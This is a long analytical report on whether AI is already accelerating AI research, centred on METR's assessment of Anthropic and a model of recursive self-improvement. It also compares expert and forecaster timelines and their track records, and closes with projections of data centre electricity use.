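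If METR's estimate is roughly right, AI research sped up sooner than even the most aggressive forecaster in the group expected, and forecasts should move somewhat earlier even if the model is discarded. The straight-line method still gives a date in the second half of 2027 without the full simulation, though it relies on the model's assumptions about research taste. The filtered model's median date was only three months after publication, so if no company has a SAR by the summer of 2027, that will count against the filtered forecast, but it will not yet be much evidence about the labour-uplift date of mid-2028.

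## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The earliest dates in the November forecasts depend on METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR what it called unprecedented access to internal data.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that the work took about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

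The staff held about 15 interviews. According to METR's list, which Mowshowitz quotes, they also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and headcount, spending on AI agents, and Anthropic's analyses of the speed-up. The interviews did not cover some especially sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld data in a few cases.

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indices rely on item response theory, a method from educational testing that places tests and test-takers on a single scale. A model can get a score without taking every test, as long as the tests taken by different models overlap enough. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by the programmer hugobowne, describes Anthropic's version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, Anthropic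 fits two straight lines to the scores over time and divides the later line's slope by the earlier line's slope.

Assuming the trend changed in October 2025, METR estimated that the index has since risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the index used to rise by 14 points a year, it would now be rising by about 27. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

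Bot Mutiny reports that the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR offered two possible reasons why this is lower than 1.9. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would probably make 1.9 an overestimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own scores could be the better guide.

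Much also depends on three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had published a lower ratio, 1.7, with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate of progress, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. He may well be right, though three recent data points are weak evidence for distinguishing a lasting change from two good jumps in a row.

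Anthropic has also reduced the number of evaluations behind the index, from 25 at earlier launches to 11 for Claude Opus 4.8. AB Statistical Consulting found in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* that this slightly shifted all the scores.

METR's overall judgment is less precise than the confidence interval. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Some of the team disagreed. The restriction matters because AECI mostly covers work that is easy to check, and progress on less clearly specified work may have sped up less.

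METR lists reasons for error in both directions. Infobae says Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration. In the other direction, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, includes evidence that some growth rates have risen further in recent months and that AECI has at times understated models' practical effects.

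Public data on the whole industry give less support to a recent acceleration. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its public index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic could have sped up without changing that trend if it started behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind models held the record in late 2024 and early 2025, so part of Anthropic's steeper slope may come from catching up. The index also doesn't include Anthropic's strongest internal models.

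The same index did speed up earlier, by about 90 per cent in April 2024. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, again driven by reasoning models. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace of progress without AI doing much of the research, so METR needed separate evidence to explain what happened at Anthropic.

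### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic kept adding compute, but it had also been doing so before October 2025. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thought a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain how long it had lasted. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025.

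The public has to take most of this reasoning on trust. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed evidence includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that disclosing what drives the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

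Even full disclosure might not settle the matter. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The 80 per cent figure is an informed guess by people who saw the data. METR's finding on training compute counters part of Imas and Garicano's argument that growing inputs are the cause, but it is harder to rule out growth in staff, data and experiments from what Anthropic allowed METR to publish.

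Anthropic has published one direct measure of AI's role in its research and development, the R&D Automation Index. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from AL0, where AI takes no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does the task fully autonomously. At AL4, AI completes most of the task from a brief instruction while a person oversees it. Claude worked at AL4 on 26 per cent of the measured work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent, but it had not reached AL5 in any area.

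These shares do not translate directly into speed. If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads had once taken 26 per cent of researchers' time and now took none, the rest would still take 74 per cent, so researchers would work only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Any larger gain would have to come from AI's help with the other tasks. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers reported early signs of such contributions. Anthropic also acknowledges a weakness in the index, which is that AI systems help to rate the work of AI systems.

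### How reliable are researchers' own estimates?

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity gains are not the same as gains for the whole company.

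METR has reason to be wary of such answers. In a randomised trial in early 2025, it gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and allowed AI on some of them. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reports that the programmers believed AI had cut their time by 20 per cent, when it had added 19 per cent. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI's effect in 2026, but programmers may still misjudge how much AI helps them.

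A repeat of the trial produced no reliable result, partly because keen users of AI chose not to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered (METR, 2026).

Other surveys suggest smaller gains than Anthropic's polls. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) reported that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Speed usually overstates value because the tasks people finish faster can include ones they would not have bothered with otherwise. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report, and objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

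Records of output don't rely on people's perceptions, but they have other flaws. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as they did from 2021 to 2024. This doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' total output if each line of code is as good and as concise as before (Kwa 2026). Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and the one about quality seems the most doubtful, since AI can easily produce long code.

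### What Anthropic concluded about itself

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safety measures to its models' abilities, contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automated research is plausibly the cause.

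Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

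Anthropic changed its position on 10 November, in a filing for its public share offering. It stated that it had met the threshold on the basis of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the filing concerns where the company expects its research to go. The filing adds a little weight to METR's conclusion, but both organisations worked largely from the same data. McCandlish had promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

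### Why doubling a researcher's output does not double progress

The reports of 12-fold productivity and METR's estimate of twofold progress can both be right, because they measure different things. Cotra shows that twofold progress might even require close to 12-fold productivity.

Suppose effective compute normally climbs ten equal percentage steps a year, four from additional chips and six from better algorithms. AI now doubles every researcher's output. The researchers still have to test their ideas on the same chips, so they do not discover improvements twice as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, a common simple formula is

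speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute),

with both inputs measured relative to what they would have been without AI. Doubling labour alone makes algorithmic progress √2, or 1.41, times as fast. Algorithms then supply about 8.5 steps a year, chips still supply four, and the total is 12.5. Researchers who are 100 per cent more productive have made overall progress 25 per cent faster.

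| Researchers' speed with AI | Speed of algorithmic progress | Overall speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.4 |

Cotra reasons in the other direction, from a doubling of overall progress to the labour gain it would require. Algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which she widens to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. Squaring those numbers gives a labour gain of 4 to 9 times. She then raises the estimate to about 10 because the easiest discoveries are made first, and researchers who have been working faster for months have already used up more of them.

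Her tenfold figure refers to speed, and hiring nine more people for each researcher would not achieve it, since large teams spend time coordinating and duplicate each other's work. She compares it to researchers living through ten days for each day outside. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain as the point at which a company would be equally happy to keep its AI help or to lose it all and have its technical staff do four hours' work in every hour. Its author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful at the time of the company's spring survey.

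Cotra notes that her result is surprisingly close to the staff's reported 12-fold gain. It would be a stretch to count this as confirmation, because her calculation is very sensitive to METR's estimate. In the table's simple model, researchers must be 2.25 times as fast for overall progress to reach 1.3 times the old rate, and about 19 times as fast for it to reach three times the old rate. Both rates are within the range METR said would not surprise it.

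### When does the feedback loop sustain itself?

A faster rate of progress may hold steady, fall back, or keep rising. The outcome depends on two opposing effects. Better AI does more research per month, which brings the next improvement sooner, but each improvement takes more research to find than the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, METR, July 2026) discusses a model of whether the first effect can be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

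Suppose AI does all the research and takes 12 months to double its software efficiency for the first time. It can then do twice as much research per month. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months, the third just under seven, and the fourth about five, so progress accelerates. If each doubling instead requires three times as much research as the one before, the intervals grow from 12 months to 18 and then 27, and progress slows. Progress accelerates only if each doubling requires less than twice as much research as the one before, which means software efficiency grows faster than the research effort needed to keep improving it.

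Forethought, a research group, compared these two growth rates using past data and concluded that software had probably been improving faster than the required research effort was growing. It inferred that a fully automated loop could produce dramatically better AI within months, even with a fixed stock of chips, though it names that fixed stock as one of the main obstacles. In the example, if labour doubles but experiment compute does not, the formula above gives only 1.41 times as much effective research. A doubling that needs 1.5 times as much research then takes 12.7 months instead of nine, and the next takes 13.5. Progress gradually slows instead of accelerating, even though ideas get harder to find at the same rate. Better algorithms could offset this by reducing the compute that experiments need, but nobody has good measurements of how much.

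METR's estimate of a twofold speedup does not show whether Anthropic has had a one-time boost or is at the start of a continuing acceleration. The estimate comes from fitting two straight lines to the data, and either case could produce the steeper second line. Cotra's point that discoveries get harder is some evidence for a working feedback loop, since AI's help must keep growing just to hold progress at the new rate. If that help stopped growing, progress would fall back towards its old pace.

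Cotra expects AI's help with research to grow. If researchers can already do a year's work in about a month, better models should shorten that time further, which would bring still better models sooner. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds like this, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year, by about November 2027. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

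Cotra's extrapolation assumes that every step in the loop will keep working at speeds nobody has observed. By the simple formula in the table, even researchers working 100 times as fast would make overall progress only about six times as fast, because chips would hold them back. Naam claims that models' reliability on companies' own research tasks is improving much more slowly than their benchmark scores. Models speed up research by doing those tasks, so if he is right, a given rise in AECI strengthens the loop less than Cotra's argument requires.

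METR looked for limits that might stop progress in the next 12 months and found no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. It therefore saw a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the possible limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it said it was not confident in its assessment. Anthropic redacted the underlying analysis, so outsiders cannot tell how close any limit might be.

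People still carry out essential parts of the loop. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to soon. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. The wait would barely slow a loop that produces a new model every six months, but it would take up about half the cycle if new models came every month.

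Direct evidence from other companies would help show whether Anthropic is unusual. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in late November OpenAI published a record of how its models' perplexity had improved over time and asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI's record covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from existing text. Such figures depend less on easily checked tasks than AECI does, but they leave out everything that later training adds, including the reasoning methods behind the 2024 acceleration.

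## What dates do experts and forecasters give, and how have earlier forecasts fared?

Most forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive were published before METR's assessment of Anthropic. The table lists forecasts from oldest to newest. They refer to different levels of capability, so rows with different years do not necessarily conflict.

| Forecaster | When stated | Level | Date or probability | Condition or status |
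|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, surveyed by AI Impacts | December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | 2042 (even chance) | Science continues without major disruption |
| The same researchers | December 2024 | Full automation of labour | 2098 (even chance) | None stated |
| OpenAI | October 2025, repeated September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A company target |
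| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | February 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a data center" | 90% within ten years | None stated |
| Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI | By April 2026 | AGI | About ten years away | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, by the institute's definition | 2050 (median) | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| The institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 (median) | AGI arrives before 2100 |
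| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | AI that builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | None stated |
| Scott Alexander, writer | June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | Ability only, not use |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | September 2026 | AGI | No date | Denies that GPT-6 Astra qualifies |
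| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | September 2026 | Human-level AI | No date | Rejects language models as a route |
| Metaculus forecasters | 26 October 2026 | First "weakly general" AI | September 2027 (median) | Must pass the listed tests |
| Metaculus forecasters | 26 October 2026 | First "general" AI | November 2030 (median) | Must pass the listed tests |
| AI Futures Project's forecasters | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
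| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year | Nobody slows development |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcast host | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 | None stated |

Only the last three rows are more recent than METR's report. The large surveys are all older, and AI Impacts' respondents answered before any of the models of 2025 and 2026 existed. People who cite "the experts" for a date around mid-century are therefore citing opinions formed before the newest evidence was available.

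### Who answered the surveys, and how the wording matters

AI Impacts polled more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. These researchers know the field but are not necessarily skilled at forecasting. Their answers also depend heavily on how a question is worded, which is why their two dates are 56 years apart.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel to track changes of opinion. Its experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The panel also has about 60 superforecasters, who earned the title through accurate predictions in geopolitical tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. In spring 2026 the institute asked the panel about AGI and repeated, for the first time, a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040.

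The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance, so the experts saw roughly a 40 per cent chance (half of 80) of AGI by 2050, and their even-odds year is later. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from two questions. The dates could also be some years later than the arrival of the technology itself, because most of the panel must first agree that it exists.

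A median also hides how much the experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

In another question, the institute describes slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asks what share of panellists will pick each as the best match. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025) objects that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI. Anyone who expects less progress still has to choose "slow", so a large vote for that scenario would not show that experts expect near-AGI by 2030.

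Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus and revise it later. About 1,800 people have forecast when the first weakly general AI will arrive, and about 1,900 have done so for the first general AI. On 26 October, forecasters put the middle half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029 for weakly general AI, and between March 2028 and October 2036 for general AI. They therefore put a quarter of the probability for weakly general AI before 23 September 2026, which was already a month in the past. Some forecasters may have thought that a qualifying system existed and only needed testing, while others had probably not updated their forecasts.

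The site's forecasts are also hard to reconcile with each other. A smaller group of 357 people expects superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding 28 months to the median date for weakly general AI, September 2027, gives January 2030. That is ten months before the median date for the first general AI, a system that can assemble a model car and pass an exam. Medians do not add exactly, but it is hard to see how superintelligence could come before such a system.

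Median forecasts have moved both later and earlier. The median for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in February 2025, July 2032 that August, and October 2032 in July 2026. By October 2026 it had moved nearly two years earlier, to November 2030, still seven months later than the February 2025 median. That shift came before METR published its November assessment of Anthropic.

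### What individual forecasters expect

Christiano helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The one-in-three figure comes from Patel's summary of Christiano's view, quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Christiano himself was less exact and spoke of a "reasonable chance" that within a year companies will produce AI much better than humans at almost everything.

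Christiano reasons partly from mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his claim that AI brought more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had. He asks what would happen if machine learning advanced as quickly. The two fields are alike in some respects, but he concedes that machine learning is messier and depends more on compute. Researchers often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, which takes more compute than checking a proof. Christiano accepts that progress must slow eventually but sees no evidence that it will within four years. In his Hinton Lectures, reproduced in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he expects much faster gains within the next year or two as AI automates AI research.

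Patel's forecast, in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*, allows about three more years. The forecast is notable because he had long questioned whether models could learn on the job as people do. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that Patel was still pressing Amodei about this in February.

The most alarmed forecasters belong to a community that Mother Jones describes as a small world. Several of them changed their dates after reading the same redacted METR report, so three early dates from this group count for less than three from people who had looked at different evidence. Mother Jones also reports that most members of the community still think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

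Another weakness of company forecasts is that the companies are selling something. Clark's probabilities, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026), can at least be scored, because he gave two dates and a fairly clear event. OpenAI's automated researcher is a goal, which the company restated in *Research acceleration* (2026). HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the March 2028 date, he added that the company might completely fail to meet it.

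Karpathy, one of the sceptics, estimates that AGI is a decade away because the present design of AI agents is not close to general ability, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). The article appeared in April, so his estimate does not account for models released since. The article also gives 2040 as AI Impacts' 2023 date for HLMI, but Grace and colleagues reported 2047, so its second-hand figures need some caution.

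LeCun's and Marcus's positions are more recent. In September, Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quoted LeCun as calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that Marcus disputed the claim that Astra was AGI. Neither view includes a date. LeCun could be right about language models even if some other design succeeded in 2030, so his claim gives little guidance on timing.

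### How earlier forecasts turned out

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, scored about 18 months of predictions about AI. He had joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, so he could compare his own answers with those of its experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) concludes that the superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

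For comparison, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked an earlier set of forecasts, the median answers to a survey about where benchmark scores would stand at the end of 2025. The table combines results from both.

| Quantity | Forecast | Forecaster | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | Survey median, in Epoch AI | 40.7% |
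| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | 23% | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | Survey median, in Epoch AI | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | 62% | Survey median, in Epoch AI | 82% |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Most forecasters, in Todd | Reached in April 2026 |
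| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | Most forecasters, in Todd | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion | Superforecasters, in Todd | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Every outcome was at or above the forecast, but the misses differ greatly in size, so not all forecasters substantially underestimated AI. In the two FrontierMath rows, Epoch AI's respondents were almost exactly right about the score at the end of 2025, while Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was far too low. He expected a lower score than they had expected for a year earlier, even though he was more optimistic about AI than most of his panel.

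Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point midway between the old trend and the new one. He had also been adding percentage points when he should have been multiplying. At low scores, benchmarks tend to follow a curve on which a rise from 2 to 4 per cent represents as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent.

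Almost nobody foresaw how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. AI Impacts' respondents gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians may need several years to confirm it, but Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of lesser open problems by October. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had forecast such progress, and Marcus had dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

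The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar verdict on its own panel in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, concluding that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This admission is fairly persuasive about benchmarks, because an organisation has little to gain from finding fault with its own experts.

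The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. It judged the description of AI agents in 2025 broadly accurate, though it thought coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than predicted. The scenario overestimated the leading company's lead over its competitors. It gave a lead of three to nine months, while *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put the actual lead at zero to two months. By August 2026, the group estimated that events had moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed.

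That percentage implies a date. The scenario came out in April 2025 and had AI pass the human level around the middle of 2027, about 27 months later. At 90 per cent of the scenario's speed, that would take 30 months, until October 2027. At 70 per cent, it would take nearly 39 months, until the early summer of 2028. But the pace differs between parts of the scenario. In September 2026, the scenario's largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year, while Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario.

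### How the choice of questions affects the verdict

A different selection of forecasts can reverse Todd's conclusion. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September, only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The four failures included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's claim that it would soon write 90 per cent of code. Extreme predictions attract attention, so a list of the loudest ones is bound to contain many that were too bold.

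Panels have the opposite problem, because people who write questions about benchmarks want tests with room for improvement, and developers then work hard to improve on exactly those tests. Results on different benchmarks are also correlated. Suppose one forecaster gave each of ten benchmark scores we now see a 40 per cent chance, and another gave each 10 per cent. If a single advance, such as reasoning models, lifted all ten scores, a reader who had trusted both forecasters equally should now favour the first by about four to one. Treating the scores as ten independent tests would wrongly raise those odds to about a million to one. Todd's ranking of the groups therefore rests on less evidence than it would if the questions were independent.

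Forecasts are hard to judge when forecasters or their colleagues do the grading. The *AI 2027* scenario includes predictions that were almost certain to come true, such as that many companies would find ways to use AI agents in their work. Kokotajlo's reputation also depends on a 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises that essay as almost entirely right, but notes that a predicted wave of AI propaganda never came and that AI beat people at the game Diplomacy three years earlier than predicted. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, volunteered on Kokotajlo's project. Many other people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers mostly remember the essay that did well.

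Older records are more mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the dates AI researchers had given for 32 milestones in an earlier survey and judged them "just right" overall, though its author admits that deciding when AI first did something is subjective. In a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute and in the number of research papers, and to a lesser extent economic indicators, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy.

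### Does being right about benchmarks earn trust about transformative AI?

There is a good case for giving less weight to the forecasts with the latest dates. People who expected slow progress underestimated the growth of AI revenue and of AI use at work, as well as test scores. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions of things AI would not do that year. One was that AI would not play a game like *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old. The paper counts that prediction as apparently already wrong by August, because one Claude model had finished *Pokémon Red* over several months and another had finished *FireRed* in about 50 hours. The latest dates in the first table come from groups that predicted too little progress even over a year and a half, and nothing suggests that they are better at forecasting 25 years ahead.

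The case against starts from the lack of any large effect on GDP or employment so far, which most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected. If forecasters tend to underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate economic effects, as in the Metaculus tournament, they could have a good record on benchmarks and still be overconfident about transformation. Amodei's forecast about code is a small example. He says it came true inside Anthropic but admits it has not across the industry, and Mowshowitz calls it clearly wrong.

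Alexander forecasts when AI will be able to do most knowledge work separately from when it will actually be doing much of it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives an even chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90 per cent of them. Adding ten years to 2034, his median date for that ability, gives about 2044. Todd's evidence could bring the 2034 date forward by years without changing the ten-year lag.

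A good forecasting record should therefore count more for some milestones than for others. An Automated Coder or a SAR would come from further progress in the skills that the software and mathematics benchmarks test, so people who predicted those scores well deserve more weight on these milestones than the panel's median expert. They deserve only a little extra weight on a tenfold rise in economic growth, which also depends on robots, regulation and firms' willingness to reorganise. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of five groups of forecasters, found none of them especially reliable and concluded that their forecasts neither establish nor rule out AGI soon.

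The forecasters' recent success, even on software, came while companies were adding chips very quickly. Alexander's reasons for expecting later dates include a world shortage of compute from about 2028, which could slow progress more than he expects if better algorithms turn out to depend heavily on hardware. Forecasters' records from 2025 and 2026 don't show how well they would predict progress during such a shortage.

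## How fast can electricity and data centre sites on Earth expand?

Data centres of every kind used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3 per cent of world demand, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year turns these totals into average power:

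485 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 55 gigawatts (GW) in 2025

950 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 108 GW in 2030

The IEA therefore expects the world to add about 53 GW in five years. The table compares that growth with the growth of AI's power use. The first three rows come from the IEA and the last two from Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use of all data centres, projected for 2025–2030 | 14% | 5.2 years |
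| Electricity use of AI-focused data centres, projected for 2025–2030 | 25% | 3.2 years |
| Electricity use of AI-focused data centres during 2025 | 50% | 1.7 years |
| Power needed to train a leading model, as of 2025 | 100% | 1 year |
| Record power capacity of a single AI data centre, since mid-2024 | 130% | 10 months |

The slow and fast rates can coexist for some years because the largest sites and training runs are still a small part of the total. If the 155 megawatts (MW) needed for a 90-day, 2025-scale training run doubled every year, a run in 2030 would need about 5 GW. AI data centres had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, and if capacity triples along with their electricity use, the 2030 run would use 5 or 6 per cent of it. A developer would still have to find 5 GW in one place or link several sites. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites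 thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

The IEA's projection, though fairly cautious, also allows computing capacity to grow much faster than electricity use, because AI hardware does about 40 per cent more computation per unit of energy each year. Over five years, that would raise efficiency by a factor of 5.4, so three times the electricity would support about 16 times the computation, a doubling every 15 months. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because older, less efficient chips stay in use.

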